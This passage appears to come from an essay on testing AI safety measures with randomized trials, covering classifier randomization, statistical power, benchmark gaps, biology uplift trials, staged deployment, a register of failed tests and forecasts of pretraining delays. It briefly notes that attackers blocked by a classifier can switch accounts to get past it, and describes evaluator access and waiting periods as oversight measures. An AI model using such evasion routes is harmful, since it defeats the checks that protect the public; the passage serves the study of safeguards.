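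For a classifier, this means randomizing by account or organization instead of by conversation. Otherwise, an attacker stopped by the new classifier could start another conversation and get the old classifier. Even with randomization by account, some attackers will switch accounts. Suppose each half would normally produce 100 harmful answers. The new classifier prevents 40, but attackers get 20 of those answers through accounts in the other half. The trial will show 60 harmful answers with the new classifier and 120 with the old one, a 50% reduction, although the new classifier prevents only 40%.

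Randomizing by account also requires more data. If each account has 20 conversations that are slightly alike (a correlation of 0.1), 5,000 conversations are only as informative as about 1,700 independent ones. The chance of detecting a fall in harmful answers from 1% to 0.5% drops from 83% to about 40%.

Tests of training methods need a different design because the method affects a whole training run. A developer who trains one model with the method and one without can send each a million prompts and still not know whether the difference comes from the method or from chance variation between runs. Google's comparison of two small runs, which suggested that a penalty had made a model less open, has this limitation. If misconduct rates typically vary by 5 percentage points from run to run, detecting a 5-point improvement with 80% power takes about 17 runs with the method and 17 without. Few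 companies could afford that many runs of their largest models, but they could test the method on small models and then check whether the result holds in a single larger run.

Before the trial starts, the developer should fix the main outcome, the analysis and the threshold for success. The threshold might be that harmful answers fall by at least half while refusals of harmless requests rise by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Without a threshold set in advance, people who want to release a model will find it easier to call a result good enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one company 25% on showing in advance that its safeguards for released models would be sufficient, because the company left that judgment to an "appropriate corporate governance body".

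*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims, instead of the usual 0.05. With 80% power, a significant result would then raise a 10% prior probability that the mitigation works to about 95%, compared with 64% at the usual threshold. The trial would need about 70% more data, which is worthwhile when the data are prompts but much harder to justify when they come from human participants.

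Outsiders should choose the attacks, and the developer should finish the safeguard before seeing them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) goes further and proposes that the law require "embedded evaluators", independent testers with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with some. Such access could reveal problems that a test of the finished product would miss, such as a filter that someone forgot to switch on. But readers will learn about these problems only if the evaluators are allowed to publish what they find.

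### Choosing an outcome

A well-designed trial can still measure the wrong thing. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. It found that 81% cover only known risks defined in advance, 89% use fixed data, and 68% consist of single exchanges. A safeguard could do well on most of these benchmarks and still fail against a new attack that builds up over ten messages.

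Most of the benchmarks (79%) mainly report how often a model passes or fails. Only 36 distinguish between degrees of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and regard the exact counts as indicative, but the gaps are too large for small errors to matter.

Refusal rates are a common outcome, but they are easy to misread because they don't reflect how common harmful requests are. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests in a category that makes up one conversation in 100, and 90% in a category that makes up one in 10,000. Out of a million conversations, it would give 200 harmful answers in the first category and 10 in the second. If the second category is biological weapons,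 those 10 could matter more, so the developer also has to weigh severity.

### What a trial with people costs

Some questions require human participants, and testing them carefully can be expensive and slow. Active Site's trial with novices in a virus laboratory cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to a post by one of its organizers that METR published in February 2026. The organizer thinks the main obstacle to running more trials is finding people who can manage them, rather than money, since some leading biology benchmarks cost about as much.

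Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, so trials like this take too long to run before every release. The organizer recommends an in-depth trial about every six months to check whether the faster tests that companies run before each release are reliable. This makes sense only if the company can still tighten its safeguards after a bad result, so it doesn't work for models with downloadable weights.

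Even a trial of this size can miss a real effect. If AI had raised the share of novices who completed the core tasks from 6.6% to 11.6%, the trial would have found a significant difference only about one time in five. It may also have underestimated how much AI helps someone who uses it well, because 40% of the participants never uploaded an image to get help. The trial covered only novices, and one with teams of experts would be much harder to run.

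The organizer also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. Filters for dangerous biology probably took months to build, and a company that starts after a bad trial result will be unprotected in the meantime. Early use gives developers time to reduce how many harmless questions a filter blocks.

### Expanding in stages

A developer can limit the damage from a bad measure by starting with 1% of accounts and expanding only if the results meet a standard set in advance. A measure adopted widely before it has been properly tested can be hard to withdraw. Vital City's *Causal Research* recounts that after the Minneapolis domestic violence experiment, 176 jurisdictions had adopted some form of arrest policy by 1987, before the follow-up experiments had produced results. Many later refined their policies, but repealing one was hard because it could look soft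 on crime. An AI company may similarly look careless if it removes an ineffective safeguard, so it will be easier not to expand the safeguard in the first place.

Developers can stage the use of a new model in the same way. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company first send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies one exact version of the model. For a fixed number of days afterward, perhaps 10 at first and later up to 90, the company could use that version only for safety testing. It could keep training the model during the wait, because banning this would encourage it to submit fewer versions for testing. Testers could still miss problems, and some problems may appear only after months of use.

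### A register that includes failures

Nobody can calculate a base rate for AI mitigations while companies publish mainly their successes. A public register would help if developers had to enter each test before it started and state the mitigation, the main outcome, the threshold for success and a deadline for reporting the result.

Suppose the register lists 60 tests, of which 9 succeeded, 21 failed and 30 have no reported result. Readers would know that the success rate is at least 15%, and that the exact figure depends on the 30 missing results. Without the register, they might have seen only the nine successes.

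There is some evidence from medicine that registration matters. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. They found a significant benefit in 17 of the 30 trials (57%) published before 2000, when registration became standard, but in only 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Other things also changed over that period, including the treatments given to control groups, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

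AI companies have reason to resist a register because a record of failures could be used against them in court and could help attackers. Because of the legal risk, Casper and colleagues want the law to require documentation instead of leaving it to each company. To reduce the risk from attackers, the register could report immediately that a filter had failed, and by how much, but withhold the method of attack until the company had fixed the weakness.

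### Forecasting the effect of a delay

Each entry in the register should also include a forecast of the effect. Comparing these forecasts with results would show over time how much to discount a company's expectations. For measures that nobody can randomize, a forecast may be the only estimate available before adoption.

Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining, the first stage of training, is one such measure. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, mainly to better protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

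The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that these capabilities arrive a median of only two to three days later in the group's model, about 6% of the length of the delay. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is delayed.

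Results from the same model also support another measure that Anthropic is trying, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for AI research. If the company did this throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposes for the whole industry, would postpone it by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 37 days, and that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results are not independent support for it.

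Nobody can check these forecasts directly, because we can't observe the same months without the delay. They are still useful for comparing options. If Anthropic's main aim were to buy time, the forecasts would be a reason to prefer a longer waiting period to another pause in pretraining.

But the forecast doesn't cover the security work that Anthropic said the delay was for. Six weeks of that work could be very valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later, or it could achieve nothing. Anthropic could test the work before pretraining starts in January by stating which kinds of theft it should prevent and letting outsiders attempt them.
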